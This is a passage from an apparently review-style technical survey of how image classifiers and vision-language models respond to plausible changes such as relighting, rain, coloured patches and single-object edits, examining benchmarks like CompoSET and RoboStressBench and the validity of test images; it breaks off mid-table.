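### A guarantee that covers the wrong changes

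If a pixel-norm limit allows changes that alter what people see, adversarial training within that limit teaches a network to ignore them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. The Euclidean distance between the two versions is 19, compared with 38.8 for the slightly brighter picture in the earlier example. A network that withstood every change up to 38.8 would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, while one that withstood only changes below 19 might misclassify a slightly brighter goldfinch.

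Replacing the pixel norm with a better distance is hard. A distance that always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels would itself solve classification, since one could copy the label of the nearest example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST digits, then the only dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, an automatic method looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing slight shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits. When pixel values could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

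The team gave these digits to a published network that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on at least 87% of the test digits when no pixel changes by more than 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the automatic examples. It agreed with people on only 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

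These figures follow almost directly from the human labels. A network that never changed its answer would disagree with people on the digits they had relabelled, which were 37% of one set and 88% of the other. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, even when the digit has changed.

A network could miss such a visible change if it rounded pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A change of 0.4 can turn a black pixel dark grey but can't push it past 0.5, so a classifier that first rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 would ignore a new grey stroke that people see at once. It could still do well on the test set, because the digits there aren't written in grey strokes. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example, in which the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST. This feature survives changes of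 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

Undefended networks agreed with people more often than defended ones. On the relabelled digits at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network matched the new label 51% of the time, while five defended ones matched it between 8% and 27% of the time. This test used only 37 digits, but the ordering was the same at a limit of 0.3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had also found defended classifiers more vulnerable to this kind of change.

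The evidence applies less directly to photographs. A limit of 0.4 equals 102/255, far above the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear in photographs once networks can withstand larger changes. Training on recoloured copies could carry a similar risk if the correct label depends on colour.

### One edit at a time

Edits to ordinary scenes are much closer to plausible changes than grey strokes on digits are. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) built 1,776 pairs of pictures from 80 computer-generated scenes. The two pictures in each pair differ by one edit, such as turning a metal tin from red to blue, and on average only 8% of the pixels change. They tested 22 dual encoders, VLMs that turn a picture and a caption into separate lists of numbers and score the match by how closely the lists agree.

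Each pair of pictures has two captions, and a model scores how well each caption matches each picture. It passes only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass 16.67% of the time, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four scores meet this condition. Every model did worse than that. The best, a version of SigLIP-2, passed 13.9% of the tests, and the worst in the paper's main comparison, a small CLIP model, passed 4.4%. The same SigLIP-2 model passed 49.5% on an earlier benchmark with the same scoring rule, where the two pictures usually show entirely different scenes. Its success there must have depended heavily on differences larger than a single edit.

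A model can detect an edit and still fail the test. Suppose the caption "a red tin" scores 0.31 with a picture of a red tin and 0.30 with a picture of a blue one, while "a blue tin" scores 0.26 and 0.28. Each caption scores higher with the matching picture, so the model detected the edit. But it fails because "a red tin" outscores "a blue tin" on the picture of the blue tin. The edit changed the scores by less than the model's general bias toward "a red tin".

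When one object changed colour, the 22 models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the tests. When two objects exchanged colours, 21 of the models passed at most 5.8%. Both colours are present before and after an exchange, so a model must represent which object has which colour to notice the change. Pass rates for materials were lower but followed the same pattern, at 1.7% to 16.4% for single changes and 0% to 4.3% for exchanges. Delisle and Perona infer that the models systematically prefer the wrong pairing after an exchange, but a general preference for one caption would also push scores below chance.

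Some VLMs that answer questions in words do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of a 200-pair sample, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 12.0% and 13.0%. These models answered separate two-option questions, so their results aren't directly comparable with the dual encoders' results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also written the benchmark's captions, which might have helped it. One of the two researchers checked every pair and discarded 22% of the attempted edits. The researchers excluded lighting changes as too hard to control, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models notice them.

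### Familiar objects with one part altered

A general VLM may describe a familiar object from memory even when the picture contradicts it. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to a shoe logo or a row to a chessboard, then asking models to count the legs, stripes or rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. The table compares these five models' average accuracy on the altered pictures with that of three smaller or more specialised models trained to count (two versions of Molmo and one of Moondream).

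| Pictures | Five general models | Three models trained to count |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 56.4% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 15.2% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 50.3% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 38.7% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 6.2% |
| Average | 17.1% | 36.0% |

The illusions raise the general models' average because the questions about them are yes-or-no and half of the pictures are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%. Across all seven tasks, 75.7% of the answers would have been right if the picture had shown the familiar version or, for the grids, had followed the surrounding pattern.

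Poor counting alone can't explain why the wrong answers match the familiar ones so closely. The extra legs weren't too hard to see either, since Moondream counted them correctly 74% of the time and people did so almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. The car logos are weaker evidence because they were often tiny.

Removing the background raised the general models' accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and more than halved the share of familiar answers. This fits the idea that recognising the object triggers the remembered answer. But the researchers also cropped the animal pictures to the legs, which may have made counting easier. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised it by just 1.9 points.

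Vo and colleagues tried to find where the information gets lost in a small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier trained on the output of its vision component told four-legged animals from five-legged ones with 95.3% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.7% and answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the language component overrides what the vision component detects. However, each fifth leg was added to an existing picture by an image generator, so the classifier may have learned to detect signs of editing as well as legs. The complete model also scored only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task that doesn't depend on knowledge of animals.

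GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, averaged 30.7% accuracy. It counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time but animal legs only 4.8%. Chessboards often have missing pieces, but a five-legged puma is hardly plausible. The animal pictures are therefore good evidence that a model can answer without checking the image, but they give little idea of how often this would cause errors on everyday photographs.

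## Do current vision-language models still have these blind spots?

Changes in light and weather are much more common than five-legged pumas. VLMs might handle such changes better than older classifiers do, because they learn from much larger and more varied sets of images. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 searched for light or rain that would mislead VLMs, but they attacked only models from 2024 or earlier. The main evidence on newer models comes from *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which collected difficult scenes of the kind a robot might encounter and used them to test 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1.

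### Searching for a misleading light

The Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), which Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When Lighting Deceives*, describes light as a sum of soft spots. Each spot has a centre $(x_i, y_i)$ in the picture, a brightness $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$. The light at a point $z$ is

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

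With three spots, the search adjusts 12 numbers. A spot's brightness falls to about 61% of its peak at one radius from the center and about 14% at two.

ITA gives the photograph and this pattern to IC-Light, a diffusion model trained to relight pictures, which redraws the scene. In principle, the new shading can follow the shapes of objects, unlike a simple brightness mask. But the spots have only two-dimensional positions, so IC-Light has to estimate how light from a real lamp would fall.

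The targets were four CLIP models, which are dual encoders that label a picture by comparing it with a list of possible labels, here 80. If $V_j$ is the similarity between the relit picture and label $j$, and $t$ is the correct label, the attack tries to raise

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\log \frac{\exp(V_t)}{\sum_{j} \exp(V_j)}$$

This loss grows as the correct label loses ground to the others. Two penalties restrain the search, so the full problem is

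$$\max_{\Lambda}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{adv} - 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{perc} - 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{dis}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the list of 12 settings. $\mathcal{L}_{perc}$ is the LPIPS distance between the original and the relit picture, and $\mathcal{L}_{dis}$ grows when two spots come too close together. (The paper joins the three terms with plus signs, but it describes the last two as penalties, which a maximisation has to subtract.)

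Liu and colleagues treat IC-Light as a system without usable gradients, so they search with CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Madan and colleagues used on rendered scenes. They try 20 settings in each of 200 rounds, which gives up to 4,000 versions of one photograph.

On 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, settings found by the search lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 97% to 46%. Random settings lowered it to 71%, about half as large a drop. For OpenAI's CLIP, random light accounted for 26 of the 42 percentage points lost.

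Those random results don't isolate the effect of light, because IC-Light redraws the whole picture. Yin and colleagues controlled for this by also scoring pictures that had gone through their diffusion model without an edit. ITA needs a similar control, such as pictures relit to match their original light. GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness, on a four-point scale, suggest that this matters. It gave the unaltered photographs 3.65, the randomly relit ones 2.2 to 2.6, and the searched ones 2.1 to 2.2, though Liu and colleagues call the naturalness of their pictures high. Most of the drop occurs even with random lights, so either the lights look odd or the redrawing leaves traces. Both would make the pictures weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary lamps.

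### When the light has too many settings

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, also relit pictures with IC-Light, using a method called LightD. It prompts GPT-4o to choose two colours and a direction for a photograph. A simple program then draws a "light image" that fades from one colour to the other, and IC-Light applies it to the scene. To mislead the target model, LightD first adjusts the colours and their balance, then every pixel of the light image.

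Adjusting the pixels of the light image causes most of the drop in caption scores. The team scored captions from BLIP-2, a VLM from 2023, with CIDEr, which counts the phrases that a caption shares with human captions and gives rarer phrases more weight. BLIP-2 scored 1.330 on the unaltered photographs. Adjusting only the colours lowered this to 1.136, adjusting only the light image lowered it to 0.868, and doing both lowered it to 0.811. The colour adjustment, which a person could describe with two colours and a direction, therefore caused a little over a third of the full drop on its own. When every pixel of the light image can vary separately, there is no particular reason to think that any set of lamps would produce it.

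GPT-4o was also instructed to choose light that will "effectively obscure the details in the image", which makes plausible lighting less likely. But its choices had little effect, since starting from random colours gave almost the same score (0.829).

Older colour attacks, adapted to VLMs, lowered accuracy nearly as much as LightD did. On questions about COCO photographs, LightD lowered BLIP's accuracy from 86.5% to 58.3%, and Hosseini and Poovendran's shift of hue and saturation lowered it to 61.2%. BLIP-2's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 40.3% with LightD and to 42.9% with the colour shift. Both models were therefore still vulnerable to a 2018 attack that varies only two numbers. Some of the lost accuracy may not reflect mistakes, though. If a question asks for the colour of a bus, a new hue changes the correct answer, and a model that reports the new colour is marked wrong.

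Yang and colleagues measured naturalness with NIQE, an automatic index on which lower scores are better. In the BLIP-2 captioning test, the relit COCO pictures scored 8.35 and the untouched photographs 9.52. Because the relit pictures scored as more natural than real photographs, NIQE can't show whether people would accept the relit pictures as natural.

### Rain and a coloured triangle

Two studies from 2026 used ITA's 300 photographs and compared their results with its published figures. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, began by mixing a fixed layer of rain $R$ into the photograph:

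$$x' = (1-w)\,x + w\,R, \qquad 0.02 \le w \le 0.7$$

The search picks the weight $w$ that most reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label, while penalizing visible change. CMA-ES then tunes the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of the raindrops, along with soft spots of light like those in ITA. Here the spots multiply the image's brightness, as the image-formation equation requires.

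Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, added a single triangle of colour. Two numbers set its position, one its size, three its colour and three its corners. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the best candidates and makes random changes to them, tries up to 50 triangles in each of 200 rounds, stopping early if the model gives a wrong label.

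The table shows the accuracy of the four CLIP models in per cent. The shadow row shows accuracy under the triangular shadow attack by Zhong and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues ran on the same photographs.

| Pictures | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Searched shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Random relighting | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
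| Searched relighting (ITA) | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Searched rain and light | 35 | 42 | 58 | 54 |
| Searched coloured triangle | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The shadow attack had misled a classifier on 98.2% of American traffic signs, but these models lose only 3 to 16 points under it. The comparison is rough because these models were tested on everyday objects. Still, the CLIP models withstand at least one of the older attacks fairly well, and EVA-CLIP, which has the largest design of the four, also loses little under ITA.

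In the rain study, the raindrops contributed more to the loss of accuracy than the light did. The loss shrank to between 12 and 20 points across the four models when Hu and colleagues removed the multi-scale raindrops, but was still 27 to 45 points when they removed the light instead. Rain streaks can cover parts of an object, and at the highest permitted weight the rain layer contributes more than twice as much to the image as the photograph does. The study has no comparison with random rain of the same strength, so it gives little idea of how these models would perform in real rain.

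The bottom rows of the table don't rank natural hazards, because ITA penalizes visible change, whereas the triangle search doesn't and can try more than twice as many candidates. The figures also depend heavily on details of the search. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 44% when Zhao and colleagues set the search simply to lower the probability of the correct label, 31% when they used the logarithm of that probability, and 29% when they also rewarded spreading the model's confidence across many labels.

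The gap between 44% and 31% is puzzling because the two versions should have done about equally well. The paper's selection rule depends only on which of two candidates has the lower probability, and taking a logarithm never changes that. The gap appears in all four models, and some other difference between the runs probably explains it, so the final figures deserve some caution.

### Is a coloured triangle a plausible change?

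The triangle is a semantic change, since anyone can describe its place, shape and colour. It is also small, covering at most about 5% of a square picture. Its corners lie on a circle whose radius is at most 0.2 of the picture's shorter side, and the largest triangle that fits in a circle of radius $r$ has an area of about $1.3r^2$. Most objects should remain recognisable, though a triangle of that size could cover much of a small one.

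As an imitation of light, it is less convincing. The digital version is a half-transparent overlay, so if the colour blends in the usual way, each pixel becomes

$$x' = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,c$$

where $c$ is the triangle's colour. Take the pale and dark surfaces from the earlier example, with values of 0.64 and 0.16. Under a white triangle they become 0.82 and 0.58, which are increases by factors of about 1.3 and 3.6. Real light would raise both by the same factor. A pure red triangle would also halve the green and blue values, whereas a red lamp adds red and takes nothing away. The overlay looks more like a piece of tinted film stuck to the photograph than a lit patch of the scene.

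Zhao and colleagues show in filmed scenes that real coloured light can mislead the models. EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP were among the models that failed in larger shares of the frames, while OpenAI's CLIP failed in a smaller share. In the digital test, OpenAI's CLIP had been by far the weakest and EVA-CLIP the strongest. The filmed examples are a selection, so the reversal may be accidental, but it is a reason not to use accuracy in the digital test to predict accuracy under real light.

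A triangle of coloured light can occur in a real photograph, but it will hardly ever have the position and colour that a search would choose. The paper reports no naturalness ratings, no check that people still recognise the objects, and no results for random triangles. Its 29% figure is good evidence that someone can deliberately mislead OpenCLIP with a local patch of colour, but poor evidence that the model has a blind spot for ordinary changes of light.

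### From labels to captions and answers

A VLM that answers in words usually contains an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which takes those numbers as input. The six VLMs in the next table use either OpenAI's CLIP or EVA-CLIP as the encoder. Liu and colleagues tested them on pictures made to mislead that same encoder, as did the two later studies. The results therefore show that the attack transfers to a new task and a new language model, but not whether it transfers to an unfamiliar encoder. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, as judged by GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

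| Model | Unaltered | Random relighting | ITA | Rain and light | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 59 | 48 | 38 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 40 | 19 | 14 | 3 |
| BLIP-2 (OpenAI CLIP) | 63 | 48 | 38 | 30 | 6 |
| BLIP-2 (EVA-CLIP) | 54 | 51 | 33 | 22 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 57 | 44 | 38 | 15 |

These losses are large, given that no one had tuned the pictures to the questions. The language model evidently can't recover what the encoder has lost. But OpenFlamingo's score of 3% is hard to explain. One of the example questions in the triangle study is a yes-or-no question, and guessing would get half of such questions right. Unless there were very few of them, something besides confusion must have lowered the score. For example, the judge may have rejected answers because of their form.

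ITA affected captions less. Their scores ranged from 70 to 79 on the unaltered photographs, 66 to 70 under random relighting and 54 to 64 under ITA. Rain and triangles lowered them to between about 42 and 59. In the rain study, each caption gets three separate marks out of ten, for naming the right objects and properties, for sounding confident, and for agreeing with human captions of the original photograph. A cautious caption of a dim, rainy picture therefore loses marks even if it is correct, and a caption that mentions the rain might too.

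### A benchmark of difficult scenes

RoboStressBench tests VLMs, without a search, under conditions that make a scene hard to see. It groups these conditions by the four factors that determine an image, $I = \mathcal{F}(M, V, L, G)$: material ($M$), viewpoint ($V$), lighting ($L$) and geometry ($G$). Wu and colleagues define "physical visual stress" as a plausible state of these factors that hides or weakens the evidence a task needs without changing the scene's meaning.

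The benchmark has 7,183 items. The team took 2,927 from existing datasets, made 2,596 by editing ordinary pictures with image generators, and found the other 1,660 online or photographed them. Six trained annotators labelled the difficulties and checked the answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for each of the 16 types of difficulty, and one item can belong to several types. It includes the two commercial models, the best performer (the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5) and a much weaker model.

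| Factor | Difficulty | Items | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Qwen3.5 35B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Dark surface | 711 | 53.5 | 48.8 | 66.5 | 43.6 |
| Material | Blends into background | 761 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 69.0 | 45.1 |
| Material | Complex texture | 551 | 58.8 | 51.8 | 64.6 | 26.5 |
| Material | Transparent | 575 | 39.1 | 45.7 | 60.7 | 13.6 |
| Material | Confusing reflections | 495 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 45.3 | 28.1 |
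| Viewpoint | Extreme angle | 212 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 56.6 | 42.5 |
| Viewpoint | Cut off by the frame | 665 | 62.8 | 57.5 | 73.2 | 54.3 |
| Viewpoint | Small in the picture | 496 | 47.4 | 48.5 | 56.7 | 36.1 |
| Lighting | Whole scene too bright | 364 | 54.4 | 45.6 | 61.8 | 33.5 |
| Lighting | Part too bright | 575 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 59.1 |
| Lighting | Whole scene too dark | 521 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
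| Lighting | Part too dark | 319 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 37.0 |
| Geometry | Partly hidden | 1,205 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 69.1 | 46.9 |
| Geometry | Bent or folded | 579 | 26.9 | 28.8 | 38.0 | 8.6 |
| Geometry | Stacked | 865 | 21.8 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 12.4 |
| Geometry | Cluttered | 1,658 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 45.8 | 24.3 |

Averaged over the types within each factor, GPT-5.5 scores about 54% on lighting, 53% on viewpoint, 48% on material and 35% on geometry. All 16 models have their lowest average on geometry, because of the bent, stacked and cluttered objects. Partly hidden objects are among the easier cases.

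A low score on a difficult picture does not by itself show that a model is over-sensitive. The model might also have failed on an easy picture of the same scene, or a person might fail on the difficult one, and the results include no human scores. The mix of tasks also matters, so the results for the same models are broken down by task below.

| Task | Items | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Qwen3.5 35B | InternVL3.5 8B |
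|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a place to put something | 949 | 54.6 | 47.0 | 50.3 | 33.9 |
| Locate a named target | 3,411 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 | 12.8 |
| Spatial relations | 1,369 | 80.3 | 70.0 | 79.0 | 67.9 |
| State of an object | 633 | 38.9 | 41.6 | 62.9 | 41.5 |
| Planning | 821 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 92.9 | 50.3 |
| All items | 7,183 | 46.2 | 44.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

The last three tasks are multiple-choice, and the other two require the model to point to a spot or draw a box. Wu and colleagues find that geometry hurts performance most when a model must locate something or judge spatial relations. Several models plan worse with difficult materials or viewpoints, and some have trouble judging an object's state in poor light.

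Larger models usually do better, though not always. Qwen3.5 rises from 49.8% with 4 billion parameters to 58.0% with 27 billion, while InternVL3.5 falls from 32.1% with 4 billion to 29.9% with 14 billion. Oddly, a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters scores 99.8% on planning, although it locates only 41.1% of named targets. Perhaps some planning questions don't depend on the difficult part of the picture, or perhaps they appeared in the model's training data.

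### How exact must a box be?

In almost half of the items, the model must locate a named target, so the overall scores depend heavily on what counts as finding it. RoboStressBench accepts a bounding box only if its overlap with the true box is at least 95% of the area the two cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and the model's box is the same size but 3 pixels to the right. The overlap is 97 columns of pixels and together the boxes cover 103, which gives 94%, so the model fails even though most people would say it had found the object.

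GPT-5.5 gets 15.0% of the boxes right at this threshold and 80.3% at the more usual threshold of 50%. RoboStressBench averages box and point accuracy, which gives GPT-5.5 about 38% and the best Qwen3.5 model about 46%. With the 50% threshold, both would score about 70%. So Qwen3.5 leads on these tasks because it draws tighter boxes, not because it finds more objects. A loose box is not a blind spot, although a robot that has to grip a thin handle may need a tighter one.

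The limit on answer length may also have affected the comparison. Every model could write at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which leaves little room to reason before answering. The overall scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 are worse at perceiving images than the Qwen models.

### The same scene before and after

The edited pictures are the most direct evidence of over-sensitivity, because Wu and colleagues could ask models the same question about the same scene before and after the edit. The edits include a strong highlight, a busy pattern on a table and extra clutter around an object. Annotators checked that the question still made sense and changed the answer where necessary. These are the average accuracies for each family of models.

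| Family | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% |

Qwen3.6 loses more than a third of its correct answers after the images are edited. Its lead over Qwen3.5 shrinks from about 11 points before the edit to 3 after it. Part of that lead may come from size, since the Qwen3.6 family includes only the larger models.

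InternVL3.5's score barely changes because it starts at 10% and has little room to fall, not because the model is robust. All three InternVL3.5 models score at least 40% on every multiple-choice task in the full benchmark, so an average of 10% suggests that the paired questions mostly ask for locations. The InternVL3.5 models and Molmo2 almost never draw a box that meets the 95% threshold, whatever the picture looks like.

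The same threshold makes the drop in the Qwen models' scores harder to interpret. Some answers may have become wrong only because the predicted box was slightly less exact. The same could happen if the image editor moved an object's outline by a few pixels and the annotators missed it. Scoring the pairs again at the 50% threshold would show how often a model really lost the object.

The paired results cover only models with public weights, so they do not show how much GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 lost. RoboStressBench and the four attack studies tested no Claude model and no successor to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 or Qwen3.6, so they provide no results for models released since June 2026.

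Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the pictures before the model answered. Their method, StressDART, uses the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to identify the main difficulty, has an image editor correct it, and gives the model both versions. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0% without further training. The corrected picture alone gave 48.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from the repair. This supports the view that some failures depend on how the scene looks and not on the question. However, the editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, had also helped make the benchmark's edited pictures, so it may be better at undoing its own highlights and shadows than at correcting those in a real photograph.

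## How do we know the model is wrong and not the test image?

RoboStressBench has no human scores, so nobody can tell how many of its pictures a person would also get wrong. Other tests that use altered photographs have the same problem. A recorded error can come from four things other than the model's reaction to the intended change.

| What went wrong | Hypothetical example | Check |
|---|---|---|
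| The edit changed the correct answer | Erasing two strokes turns an 8 into a 3, and the model answers "3" | People label the altered picture without seeing the original |
| The edit removed the evidence | Added fog hides the bus | Measure how human accuracy falls as the change gets stronger |
| The editor left traces that cause the error | Redrawing the street smears the outline of the bus | Run the picture through the editor without asking for a change |
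| The original label was wrong or incomplete | A photograph labelled "desk" also shows a laptop | People relabel the original |

An image can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth. For example, an 8 edited into a 3 may be legible and free of editing traces, but its original label is now wrong.

### When the edit changes the answer

Software engineers use programs called test generators, which alter or draw pictures until a classifier gets them wrong. The generators treat each picture's original label as still correct. Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked whether it was, using 220 online assessors, in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They ran five generators with one starting label for each dataset: "5" for MNIST digits and for house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and "pizza" for ImageNet.

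Two people labelled each picture or marked it as outside the task, and the researchers dropped pictures the two disagreed on. In the table, "valid" is the percentage of pictures that people judged to be part of the task. "Kept" is the percentage of valid pictures that people still gave the original label.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST valid / kept | SVHN valid / kept | ImageNet valid / kept |
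|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Patches or overall brightness | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Faint pixel noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Input numbers of a generative network | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative network | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

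The assessors agreed on whether 74 of Sinvad's 100 house-number images were valid, and judged 67 valid. But they saw the original digit, a 5, in only about six. In most of the others, the generator had produced a convincing image of a different digit, which the classifier may well have labelled correctly.

The DLFuzz result is harder to explain, because faint noise rarely turns one digit into another. House numbers are often blurred, and some pictures include part of a neighbouring digit, so people might have disagreed with the original labels too. The ImageNet figures look better, but they cover a single class, with 20 pictures per generator.

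A search for failures also selects edits that change the label. Suppose 40 of 1,000 edits change the label, and the model gives the new label every time. If the model also errs on 40 of the other 960, a test that uses the original labels records 80 failures. Half of these are correct answers, even though the editor preserved 96% of the labels.

A generator that often makes classifiers fail may also produce many images that no longer match their labels. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) compared their generator with GIFTbench and Mimicry on ImageNet classes. Their generator and GIFTbench always made the classifiers fail, and Mimicry did so in 82% to 95% of cases. People still saw the intended object in about 79% of the images from the authors' generator, 46% of those from GIFTbench and 29% of those from Mimicry. Only 20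 people judged the images, their agreement was at most fair, and the GIFTbench figure is based on four images.

Restricting a generator to more typical pictures can help. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), this raised the share of MNIST failures that people accepted as valid from 44% to 80%, though there were only two assessors. But the test may then miss failures on unusual digits.

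Some editors preserve labels much better. When people checked 300 pictures from *DILLEMA* (2025), which combines a language model with a diffusion model, they confirmed all but one label. That sample came from all the edited pictures, whereas Riccio and Tonella's assessors saw only failures, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In driving scenes, DILLEMA preserved the pedestrians in 11 of the 13 cases on which people agreed. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but when an edit deletes a pedestrian, a model that detects none is correct, even though the test counts it as a miss.

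### Why a good score doesn't prove that the label survived

Checking thousands of pictures by eye takes a lot of work, so researchers often rely on an automatic score such as perceptual distance. A small distance shows that most of a picture's features have hardly changed, but the label may depend on a small part of the picture. For example, a traffic light of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.8% of a 224 by 224 photograph. Turning it from red to green adds little to a distance averaged over the whole picture, but it changes whether a car may go.

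In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), the researchers guided a diffusion editor with a random classifier, which contains no information about the classes. They expected no meaningful changes. The edited pictures stayed close to the originals in perceptual distance and scored well for realism, but a separate network assigned almost 20% of them to a new class. Some of those switches may be the separate network's mistakes, since no person checked them.

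A naturalness score can't detect a wrong label, because it doesn't use the label. A sharp photograph of a pineapple is natural even if the test set labels it a goldfinch. Such scores can also be poor measures of naturalness. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and compared six attacks. The attack with the best combined result on eight automatic measures was the one people found most obvious. Its pictures averaged −1.69, while the real photographs in the same experiment averaged 1.03.

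Even human ratings of realism don't tell us whether the test image is wrong. A purple frog looks altered but is still a frog, while many of Sinvad's house numbers look fine but show the wrong digit. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) therefore asked people both whether a picture was real and whether the edit had left the correct answer unchanged.

Automatic validators are meant to assess the content more directly. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the picture is unlike the training data. The validators matched human judgements of validity 78% of the time. However, one rejected 59 legible MNIST digits from DLFuzz, and both accepted every ImageNet picture, including four from Sinvad that people had rejected. Neither validator tests whether the label has changed.

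*LANCE* discards a rewritten caption if the new words are too close in meaning to the true class. It then uses CLIP to check that the picture has changed in the same way as the caption. The CLIP check is useful for filtering out failed edits, but Delisle and Perona found that this kind of model is poor at matching captions to pictures that differ by a single edit.

### How much change can people tolerate?

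A label can remain true after the picture has become too dark or blurred for anyone to recognize what it shows. Researchers can find where that happens by plotting human accuracy against the strength of the change. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured this with about 2,000 online participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. For each of eight kinds of change, the team altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and collected five answers for every altered picture and every original. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, because the clearer one could have revealed the answer.

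The team needed a common scale for changes as different as blur and frost. It used VIF, an automatic estimate of how much visual information survives, and defined the strength of a visible change that degrades the picture as

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')$$

Invisible changes and improvements count as zero. The researchers then sorted the pictures by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the strength $t$ at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. Up to that strength, they require a model to be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on unaltered ones:

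$$\text{accuracy}(f \mid \Delta_v \le t) \;\ge\; \text{accuracy}(f \mid \text{originals})$$

This method also relies on an automatic score, but only to order the pictures. People's answers decide where to stop.

A separate limit applies to consistency, which is how often people give the same answer, right or wrong, for an altered picture and its original. These are the limits for ImageNet photographs.

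| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
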